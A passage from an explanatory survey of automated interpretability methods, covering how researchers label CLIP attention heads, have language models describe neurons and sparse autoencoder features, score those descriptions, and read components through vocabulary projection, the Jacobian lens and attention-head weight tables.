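Gandelsman and colleagues first checked which layers contribute directly. When they replaced the contributions of all MLPs with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to the attention layers before the last four also made little difference, so they focused on the 64 heads in those last four layers.

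The TextSpan algorithm starts with 3,498 sentences, most of which describe images in general terms. It computes the dot product of each sentence's vector with a head's contribution on many images. It then selects the sentence whose dot product varies most across the images, since one with the same value on every image would not help identify what the head distinguishes. Finally, it removes the selected sentence's direction from the head's contributions and from the other sentences, so that the next selection captures something new.

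For one head, the first three sentences describe a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so Gandelsman and colleagues label it "shapes". Other heads specialise in colours, numbers of objects or geographical locations. When they kept only the part of each head's contribution that lies along the directions of its 60 sentences, and averaged out the rest, CLIP still reached 72.77% accuracy. The sentences therefore preserve most of what CLIP needs for this task, but 60 sentences make a long description of a single head.

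They also used the labels to correct a known error. CLIP tends to mistake water birds for land birds when the background is land, and land birds for water birds when the background is water. Averaging out the heads labelled as responding to locations raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%. Part of this improvement might not depend on the labels, since removing ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. Some heads had no recognisable role. Some of these may have no role at all, while others may do something that the 3,498 sentences don't mention or make sense only in combination.

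*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extends the method to six versions of CLIP. People labelled five heads by hand, and ChatGPT labelled the rest from their sentences, using those five as examples. By the study's measure, the heads of the two largest models were less entangled (0.34 and 0.36) than those of the four smaller ones (0.44 to 0.54).

### Newer models and features

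More recent work often uses general-purpose models both to describe units and to check the descriptions. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) studied the 352,256 MLP neurons of LLaVA 1.5, which takes in images and text together. They showed GPT-4o images in which the patches where a neuron was most active were the most visible, and asked it for a description. Another model then outlined whatever the description named in an image, and they correlated the outlined area with the neuron's activations. This resembles Network Dissection, except that models supply both the words and the outlines. Some neurons responded only to images or only to text, while others responded to both, usually with the same meaning. For example, one was active on both pictures of doughnuts and the word.

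Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (September 2026) examined sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of neurons in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They trained three kinds of SAE on three image models and three datasets, which gave 27 combinations. They divided each image into a grid of 16 patches and had a model caption every patch. A language model then read the captions and activations for five images and described the feature. It used this description and the captions of ten other images to predict the feature's activations on them. Five of the ten had high activations and five were chosen at random.

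The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the combination. It never exceeded 0.17 for one kind of SAE and was always above 0.27 for another. All 27 SAEs reconstructed the original activations well, accounting for between 89% and 99% of their variation, so good reconstruction did not guarantee describable features. None of the other common measures of SAE quality correlated strongly with the description score, including one designed to measure whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other.

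Chiaburu and colleagues also gave the task to 16 people, whose scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. This is based on only 14 images and two features, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87. Shuffling the captions reduced the language model's score to about zero, so its original score was not due to chance. A low score is harder to interpret because the captions may leave out the visual detail that a feature responds to. Many of the resulting descriptions also used rather generic words.

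## How does a language model write a description from the text that activates a neuron?

A neuron in a language model responds to text, so the examples that activate it most can be included directly in another language model's prompt. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in this way to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first acted as the explainer, writing a description from examples of a neuron's activations. It then acted as the simulator, using only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The better these predictions match the real activations, the higher the description's score. Most later methods follow this procedure but use cheaper models, different examples or other ways of scoring.

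### From activations to a score

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which reused OpenAI's code, researchers at OpenAI first ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. The prompt for GPT-4 lists every token in these excerpts next to its activation, rescaled to a number from 0 to 10. For the invented neuron that responds to Texan cities, part of the list might be "from" 0, "Dallas" 10, "to" 0, "Houston" 9. The prompt also includes a few other neurons' activations with finished descriptions, as examples of the kind of answer to give. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one of the resulting descriptions, "movies, characters, and entertainment".

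The simulator then gets the description and a new excerpt without activations. For each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the average of these numbers, weighted by probability, is the predicted activation. If it gives 10 a probability of 70% and 0 a probability of 30%, the prediction is 7. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

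r = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (s − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are the averages and the sums run over all tokens. Suppose the text is "She left Dallas for Tulsa" and the neuron's real activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2), because it also responds weakly to a city just outside Texas. From the description "Texan cities", the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both lists have an average of 2. The deviations from it are (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2), so the top of the fraction is 60 and r = 60/√(48 · 80), or about 0.97. From a wrong description, the simulator might predict (0, 5, 0, 0, 5). The top is then −10 and r = −10/√(48 · 30), or about −0.26.

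Missing Tulsa barely lowers the good description's score, because the peak at "Dallas" dominates the sum. Correlation also ignores scale, so the score would still be 0.97 if the simulator predicted 1 instead of 10 for "Dallas". A high score therefore means that the simulator located the strongest activations, but it may reveal little about the weaker ones.

The choice of test excerpts also affects the score. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain almost no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*, teaching notes). The random excerpts lower the scores of descriptions that are too broad, since the simulator will predict activations where there are none.

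Bills and colleagues checked the score against the neuron's effect on the network. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much this changed GPT-2's output probabilities, compared with substituting the neuron's average activation. This took too much computation to do routinely, but they found the correlation a reasonable substitute. They were also concerned that GPT-4 might write descriptions that helped the simulator but made no sense to people. But when they asked people to compare descriptions, people preferred the ones with higher scores.

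### What GPT-4 could describe in GPT-2 XL

According to OpenAI, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The average score was 0.151. Lee and colleagues note that the thousand highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, where Geva and colleagues had found mainly superficial patterns in a different model. OpenAI describes most of these high-scoring neurons as not very interesting. Its researchers found some less trivial ones, including neurons that respond to similes, by comparing neurons' activations with predictions based only on the current token.

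A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find it. In one of OpenAI's attempts to improve the scores, GPT-4 proposed texts that might contradict its description, then revised the description after seeing the neuron's real activations on them. This raised scores, though OpenAI's announcement does not give the size of the gain. Larger models also wrote better descriptions on average, but even GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Scores fell sharply when the model being described was larger, possibly because later layers are harder to describe.

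The researchers also looked for directions that would be easier to describe than neurons. They started with a random direction in a layer, had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction to make its real activations better match the simulated ones. They repeated this several times. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This is evidence that the layer contains directions with simple descriptions, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses those directions, since the procedure selects them for being easy to describe.

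### Choosing among many descriptions

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because Llama's neurons are gated, the researchers collected each neuron's most positive and most negative activations separately and wrote a description for each sign. Llama is a chat model, so they used text from both web pages and conversations with chatbots.

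Their main change was to generate many candidate descriptions and keep the best. The explainer gets 10 to 20 excerpts at a time, and changing the selection for each attempt produces different candidates. For example, the top excerpts for one neuron in the last layer included "NOTABUG" from a software bug report and the Italian word "stabilito". One candidate, about stability, reliability and questions of quality, scored 0.08. Another, about certain capital letters such as "A" and "B", scored 0.28. A third, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

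Scoring this many candidates with a large model would have been slow and expensive, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator, which predicts activations directly from a description and an excerpt. They wanted to train it on accurate descriptions but didn't yet know which ones were accurate. They therefore trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to rank the candidates for other neurons, and trained a second simulator on the highest-ranked ones.

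They also fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. It wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each sign of 2,000 neurons, and they trained it on the best of each 50. With 50 candidates, the fine-tuned model reached a score for which the original would have needed about 150. For the full catalogue, it wrote 25 candidates for each sign of each neuron. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

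To compare these descriptions with human ones, one of the researchers described 100 random neurons from the same examples. The researcher could check each attempt with the simulator and revise it, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on new text and the human ones 0.55. The explainer had an advantage, because it had 25 attempts at each neuron and the researcher made about three. The simulator had also learned from descriptions by a similar explainer, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test using a larger Llama model that they had not fine-tuned as the simulator. Both scores fell, to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones.

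Simulation scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The same descriptions of the same neurons scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so the gap between 0.61 for Llama and 0.151 for GPT-2 XL does not measure how much easier Llama's neurons are to describe. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's own skill at finding patterns. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could make this worse, because the simulator may learn links between wording and activations that a human reader would not recognise. Their scores also come mostly from top-activating examples, as in the original method.

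### Descriptions for millions of features

Sparse autoencoders can have far more features than a model has neurons, so the cost of each description matters even more. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for describing these features at the research group EleutherAI. They record each feature's activations on 10 million tokens of text. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, gets 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed after each excerpt. On its blog, EleutherAI also describes giving the explainer the tokens that a feature promotes, which can make the description more precise.

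Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features in this way costs $200. This covers writing one description per feature, but not choosing among candidates or scoring. Simulating the activations of 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each would cost between $3,600 and $18,700 with the same Llama model, so they also used cheaper tests. In the detection test, a model only has to decide from the description which excerpts activate the feature. This costs about $590 for 100,000 features, nearly 30 times as much as writing their descriptions.

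Tests that needed less computation made it possible to compare different ways of choosing examples. One feature in Google's model Gemma 2 9B responds to the word "buffer" and to related strings. The explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when it saw only the top-activating examples. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it also included "buff", meaning an enthusiast, and the television character Buffy. The narrow description had a detection score of 0.74 and the broader one 0.93, where guessing gives about 0.5.

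For another feature, the top examples worked better. The explainer used them to write a description about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89. When it got examples from the whole range, it wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Weakly activating examples can show that a description is too narrow, but they can also obscure a pattern that is clear in the strongest examples. Overall, the whole range gave slightly better descriptions, with a median detection score of 0.74 compared with 0.72 for the top examples.

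### Graphs and patterns instead of sentences

Free-text descriptions are easy to read, but they can be vague, and thousands of them are hard to compare automatically. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) replaced the text with a graph of the words that make a neuron fire. They tested the method on a six-layer transformer with an activation function meant to make neurons less polysemantic.

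The method starts from a neuron's top examples and finds the token with the highest activation in each. It trims the preceding text to the shortest stretch that still produces at least half of the original activation on that token. It then blanks out each remaining token in turn to see which ones affect the activation. For the important tokens, a small language model generates replacements, and the method keeps any new text that still produces more than half of the activation. Finally, it merges all these sequences into a graph that leads from the token where the neuron fires back through the context needed to activate it.

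A program can use the graph to predict where a neuron will fire, without using a language model as a simulator. Foote and colleagues scored these predictions with the F1 score, which is high only if the graph predicts most of the real firings and makes few false predictions. On new top-activating examples, the graphs averaged 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last. A table of the tokens that had activated each neuron, ignoring context, scored 0.53 and 0.27. Neurons in later layers often respond to ideas that many different words can express, and the graph covers only words that appeared in the examples or that the small model suggested, so a graph for our Texan neuron might include Dallas and Houston but miss Amarillo.

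The graphs make it easy to search for neurons with a particular behaviour. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same token appeared as both context and firing token, and found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens, as long as they are part of a repeated sequence. Other graphs fall into separate pieces, which may indicate a polysemantic neuron. One of these graphs has separate pieces for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". Building graphs for all of the model's neurons took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor.

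Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tried to combine this precision with the ability to describe meanings. Ordinary regular expressions, or regexes, are patterns that programmers use to search text. A semantic regex has three basic elements:

- a symbol matches an exact string, such as "color"
- a lexeme matches the different forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring"
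- a field matches words from a category, such as "red" and "blue" for colours

The parts of a pattern can follow one another, as in `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` for a politician's surname after a title. They can also be alternatives, or apply only in a certain context. For example, a pattern for colour words in the context of politics matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".

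A language model writes the patterns from top-activating examples, much as it would write free-text descriptions. Boggust and colleagues compared the patterns with two kinds of free-text description on features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. One kind came from OpenAI's lists of tokens and activations, and the other from ordinary text with the active tokens marked. GPT-4o-mini wrote and tested all the descriptions.

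They conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text, but this depends on the test. New texts that a model wrote to fit semantic regexes activated the features about as well as those it wrote to fit free-text descriptions from marked excerpts. On the detection test, semantic regexes averaged between 0.79 and 0.81 for the three sets of features, while free text from marked excerpts averaged 0.85 or 0.86 and free text from OpenAI's format averaged between 0.77 and 0.79. The prompts differed in how many examples they contained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language. GPT-4o-mini had only a short introduction to the new syntax, which may have put semantic regexes at a disadvantage.

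The clearest advantage of semantic regexes is consistency. Boggust and colleagues described the same features repeatedly, using different samples of examples. The descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time for semantic regexes, 12.2% for free text from OpenAI's format, and never for free text from marked excerpts. This test is strict for sentences, since two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. But identical wording makes it easier to find features that have the same function. For example, two features that both respond to the token "Advertisement" had different free-text descriptions but the same semantic regex.

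In a user study, 24 AI specialists read descriptions of features from GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that should not. The researchers compared the highest activation on the first three with the activation on the fourth. On 9 of 12 features, participants did at least as well with semantic regexes as with free text. One feature responds to the words "expected to". Its free-text description added that the phrase indicates anticipation. One participant therefore thought that a sentence merely mentioning the words would not activate the feature, but it did activate the feature strongly.

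Short patterns could mislead people too. The pattern for a feature that responds to days of the week led many participants to write single words such as "Monday", which activated it only slightly. The free-text version mentioned days "indicating specific events", and people wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly. Only about six people used each version of each description, and all worked at the researchers' organisation. Because the researchers chose features for which both versions were accurate, the study shows how well people understand accurate descriptions, but not how often the methods produce them.

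### Prompt, explainer and dataset

Changing the prompt can change a description considerably, even with the same explainer and neuron. The project page of *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* compares GPT-4's descriptions of a neuron in layer 2 of GPT-2 XL. With OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-4 wrote that the neuron responds to words and numbers ending in "ck", and human raters gave this description 4.2 out of 5. With a prompt that only marked the active tokens in brackets, the description listed number series, programming syntax and references to American history and sports teams, and it scored 2.4. With a prompt that also listed these tokens and their activations, the description mentioned "checks and balances", checks in computer code and the letters "ck" in other words, and it scored 5.0.

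Averages across many neurons hide such differences. Lee and colleagues tried a simpler prompt, which gave the excerpt as ordinary text followed by a list of its most active tokens. With this prompt, the average rating of the weaker GPT-3.5 rose from 3.5 to 4.3, and its simulation score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. GPT-4's score only changed from 0.121 to 0.124, which could easily be chance, but the new prompt was also cheaper because it was less than half as long. Choi and colleagues likewise found that marking active tokens in the text worked better than listing an activation after every token. In their tests, asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered scores, perhaps because its guesses became less varied.

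Paulo and colleagues tested several other choices on the features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They changed one thing at a time and measured the median detection score:

| Change | Median detection score |
|---|---|
| Standard method (Llama 70B, 40 examples) | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.71 |
| 60 examples | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B as explainer | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 |
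| A person as explainer | 0.74 |
| Text from a different dataset, the Pile | 0.76 |
| A description of some other feature, chosen at random | 0.51 |

These differences are small compared with the differences between features. With the standard method, a quarter of the features scored below 0.63 and another quarter above 0.85. A better explainer seems to help only up to a point, at least on this test. The simulation score also depends on finding the right tokens. The person did better on it than any of the models, with a median of 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude, but described only 100 features.

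When the explainer finds no pattern, its output may still be published as a description. Neuronpedia, a public website of neurons and features, has a GPT-2 feature whose description reports no specific pattern and calls it "Neuron 4", although its number is 2771, probably because the prompt contained three worked examples before it. Another entry contains the explainer's unfinished reasoning, in which it considers several possible patterns without settling on one. Units that respond to several unrelated subjects are especially likely to cause problems, because most methods ask for a single description. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that this produces vague generalisations.

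The dataset also determines which features a method can describe. In Paulo and colleagues' standard sample, about 15% of the autoencoder's features never fired, so the explainer had no examples of them. In a sample from the Pile, which was closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired. Among the features that fired often enough, descriptions from the two datasets scored about equally well. But both datasets are broad, and each description was tested on the kind of text it came from. The comparison therefore can't rule out the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where a unit's apparent subject depended on the dataset.

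## Can a description be read from a component's weights or its effect on the output?

A description based on the text that makes a neuron fire can miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, for example, promotes "John" in text about password crackers and in text about the Gospels, but someone who read only the text might look for a link between the two topics. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the neuron adds a fixed vector and the context sets only the amount. That vector is stored in the model's weights, so one can examine it without running the model.

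### Projecting onto the vocabulary

The simplest way to read an output vector is to treat it as if it were the final residual stream. One rescales it as the model would, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and ranks the tokens by the result:

scores = W_U · norm(w_out)

A positive activation promotes the tokens at the top of the ranking and suppresses those at the bottom. A negative activation does the reverse. The "John" neuron works through negative activations, so someone who read only the top of its ranking would see only the tokens it suppresses.

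Vocabulary projection covers only the direct route from the neuron to the logits and ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output vector. This matters much more near the start of the model than near the end, which may be why Geva and colleagues almost never found a match between the token an early neuron most promotes and the next word. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, has the same weakness. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that the logit lens assumes an early layer's representation already has the geometry the final layer requires.

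Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, one for "the place is in Texas" and one for "the next word is Austin". An early neuron's output vector is (1, 0), and the unembedding vector of "Austin" is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the projection shows no connection between the neuron and "Austin". But if later layers add 0.8 to the second coordinate for every 1 in the first, the neuron's total contribution to the final stream is (1, 0.8), which raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.8.

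### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what later layers do to a vector on average. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final stream changes for a tiny change in each coordinate of the earlier one. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts. In the example with two coordinates, J would have the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 1). To read a vector, one multiplies it by J before applying the unembedding:

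scores = W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · w)

Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens for whole activation vectors, and Shone and Dunlap apply it to the output vectors of neurons.

Because the average includes later positions, the lens can pick up effects that attention heads carry to later words, such as when a neuron fires on "Dallas" and influences a word further on. Averaging over prompts separates what a vector tends to make the model output from its effect in one particular context. However, an effect limited to a few contexts may almost disappear from the average, and effects in opposite directions may cancel out. The derivatives also describe the effects of tiny changes, whereas a neuron may add a large vector.

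The lens can find concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the readouts included "halfway" and "done". But Gurnee and colleagues report that readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic version also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

Attempts to reproduce the results have had mixed success. The invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include one by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. But *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the new lens did worse than the logit lens on that model. That test computed the average from 30 and 150 text sequences instead of the original 1,000 prompts, so the small sample or the older model could explain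 the failure.

Other researchers have tried to make the early layers readable. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the derivatives are computed, following layerwise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its parts. This reduces the errors that build up on the way back through the layers and reveals some concepts that the J-lens misses. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, adopts the same change. It also sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each cluster and combines the matrices using learned weights. In practice, these weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. In preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

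The survey *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) covers logit lens variants that existed by late November 2026 and points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing them. The published comparisons mainly concern whole activations, so a lens that reads these well may still do poorly on a single neuron's vector, which is only a small part of the residual stream.

### Adding effects to automatic descriptions

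A ranked list of tokens is not yet a description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave such lists to GPT-4o mini, the explainer in their study, and compared the results with descriptions based on activating text. They produced the lists in two ways:

- VocabProj projects a unit's output vector onto the vocabulary and takes the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
- TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts, first normally and then with the unit held at a high activation. It averages the change in each token's logit and takes the 20 tokens at either end.

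The first method needs only one matrix multiplication. The second takes more computation but includes the effect of later layers.

The researchers tested the descriptions on 12,160 units: neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small. For the input test, another model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. For the output test, the model containing the unit continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers held the unit at high activations. They did the same with two randomly chosen units. A judge model then had to use the description to pick out which of the three sets of text came from the right unit, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

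Each kind of description did better on its own test, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. For Llama's neurons, descriptions based on activating text passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests, beating the best single method by 6 to 10 points on Gemma's features. The main exception was Choi and colleagues' catalogue of descriptions for Llama's neurons, which remained the best on the input test. Those descriptions were chosen for how well they predict activations.

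The best descriptions passed the output test about 66% of the time for residual-stream features, but only 45–50% of the time for units in MLP layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which makes their units hard to steer. VocabProj also did worse in early layers. The output test is somewhat artificial because it holds a unit at a high activation at every position, so a description that passes may not capture what the unit does at its normal strength.

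The researchers also read the descriptions of 100 Gemma features where the activating-text and VocabProj versions had each passed both tests. The two were similar in 41 cases, and the VocabProj version was broader in 23. In another 23, they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For instance, one feature fires on references to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. In the remaining 13, the two had no clear relation, even though both had passed.

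Output vectors can also help find text that activates a feature when none is known. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as never firing. They had a model write sentences from the output-based descriptions, and also strung together random tokens from the two lists. At least one prompt worked for 62% of the residual-stream features, but for only 9% of those in MLP layers. In about three quarters of the successful cases, a prompt with just one token after the start-of-text marker was enough. These features can therefore fire, but such prompts are so unlike ordinary text that the results give little evidence about whether the features matter in normal use.

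### Input and output directions

A unit's weights also contain information about what activates it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use both sides of a feature and no explainer. They compare the direction that determines when the feature fires with the model's embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors, and the direction that the feature adds with the unembedding matrix:

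input scores = W_E · w_enc

output scores = W_U · norm(w_dec)

They call a feature "semantic" if its ten highest tokens are similar in both spelling and embedding and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top output tokens.

About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualified on the output side. This figure depends heavily on the cutoffs, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median of a single layer, so no more than half of that layer's features could pass. The spelling criterion also counts against a feature that promotes the names of different animals, for example. Differences between layers are more informative than the overall share.

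In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had coherent output tokens, but over half did in the last layer. On the input side, many features were coherent at the start of the model, but hardly any were after the first third. An early feature in Llama may therefore look meaningless under vocabulary projection because it responds to an input token rather than directly promoting an output token.

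Gemma 2 is different because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Its features' input and output directions also tend to be closely aligned. Both projections yielded many coherent features in the first and last layers and fewer in between. So a coherent list of "promoted" tokens from an early layer of Gemma 2 may partly reflect what activates the feature.

To check that the output lists reflect real effects, Liu and Deng removed semantic features one at a time on the prompts that activated them most. They compared the resulting change in the logit of each feature's top token with the change from removing a non-semantic feature of matched size at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones.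 The test used the semantic features' strongest activations, where effects should be easiest to detect.

Features without coherent tokens may still have a function. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's output direction by the matrices that heads in the next layer use to compute attention weights. The results indicate how much the feature changes which positions the current position attends to, and how much later positions attend to the current position. A description made only of words would miss this influence on attention, which was greatest in the middle layers, where relatively few features have coherent tokens.

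### What an attention head does with a token

An attention head has no fixed output vector, because what it adds depends on the positions it attends to. What it does with any given input is nevertheless fixed by its weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use this to build a table of every possible pair of tokens:

M = E · W_VO · U

The matrix product E W_VO U has a row for each token, where E is the embedding matrix, U is the unembedding matrix, and W_VO is the head's matrix for turning what it reads into what it adds. The row for "France" contains a score for each token that the head might promote if it attended only to "France". If "Paris" ranks high in that row and "Cairo" ranks high in the row for "Egypt", the head probably maps countries to capitals.

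Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, scores a head on a relation by the share of known pairs in which the second token is among the top few in the first token's row. For most relations this means the top 10, or the top 25 in Llama models because of their larger vocabulary. For example, if the capitals of three out of four countries are near the top of those countries' rows, the head scores 0.75. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 0.15. In six models, they looked for 20 relations, including translation into French, antonyms and first letters. The bottom of each row can reveal heads that suppress a token instead of promoting it.

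They first compared the scores with what heads in Llama 3.1 8B do on prompts such as "This is a document about England". For countries and capitals, the scores correlated with the heads' outputs at 0.85. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when they forced the heads to attend only to the word, and 0.36 with normal attention. The table does not include the matrices that determine where a head attends, so it can show what a head would do with a token but not whether it attends to that token.

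Ablation gave stronger evidence that the heads matter. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads with the highest scores for countries and capitals, one model's accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to zero, while its accuracy on other tasks did not change. Removing random heads only reduced accuracy at naming capitals to 95%. Removing the heads with the highest scores for comparatives, such as "bigger" for "big", lowered accuracy at forming them from 91% to 20%. It also lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%, so some of these heads evidently do more than form comparatives.

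A list of 20 relations will miss any operation not on it. MAPS therefore has a second mode, which finds the tokens whose vectors a head's matrix enlarges most and lists what the head maps them to. GPT-4o then looks for a pattern in these mappings. It described 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and between 60% and 96% of those in the middle and upper layers. One operation it found maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Human judges found most of the descriptions plausible.

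Both modes assume the stream contains only a token's original embedding. By the middle of a model, earlier layers have added much more, such as the "Texas" direction in the Dallas example. A head's row for "Dallas" may not show what the head does with these additions.

### Training a model to describe directions

The methods above depend on lists of tokens, which are a poor fit for anything that is hard to express in single words, such as a feature that tracks position in a text. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, instead train a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. The model gets a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At one layer, they add the feature's direction v to the residual stream h at several positions in the prompt:

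h′ = h + α · n · v / |v|

Dividing by |v| gives all directions the same length. Here n is the average length of the stream vectors at those positions, and α sets the strength. The later layers are then trained to produce the feature's Neuronpedia description. After training, the model can describe a new feature without searching for text that activates it.

For features not in the training data, a judge model decided whether the new description agreed with Neuronpedia's. The table shows how often the two agreed for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, each trained on 12,000 descriptions per layer.

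| Model | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% | 18.7% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 24.5% |

With 48,000 training descriptions, the largest model reached 52.3% at its earliest layer. Larger models did better throughout. Results were worst at the latest layers, perhaps because fewer layers remained to turn the direction into text.

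Meng and colleagues criticise descriptions based on activating text as superficial, but they trained and tested their model on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which are based on such text. Agreement with these descriptions therefore shows that a direction contains a good deal of information about when its feature fires, but not that the model has learned to describe the feature's effect. Where the two descriptions disagree, either could be wrong. The researchers also filtered out features whose activating examples showed no clear pattern, which probably made the task easier.

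Other experiments suggest that the model does more than recall familiar descriptions. When Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, the model's description combined their meanings, and when they reversed a direction, the meaning shifted accordingly. With a simple linear map, the largest model could also describe features from the smaller ones without new training descriptions.

Natural language autoencoders have a similar name and also turn vectors into text, but they do not describe fixed components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the whole residual stream at a single token and another to reconstruct the stream from that description. At the token "Dallas", the description would cover whatever the stream contained, to which thousands of neurons and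 many heads may have contributed. The reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions can contain false details, such as naming a king when the text mentions only his dynasty, but editing them can still change what the model does. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a half-finished rhyme, then steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The rhyme changed about half the time.

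## Can an AI agent find a better description by running experiments?

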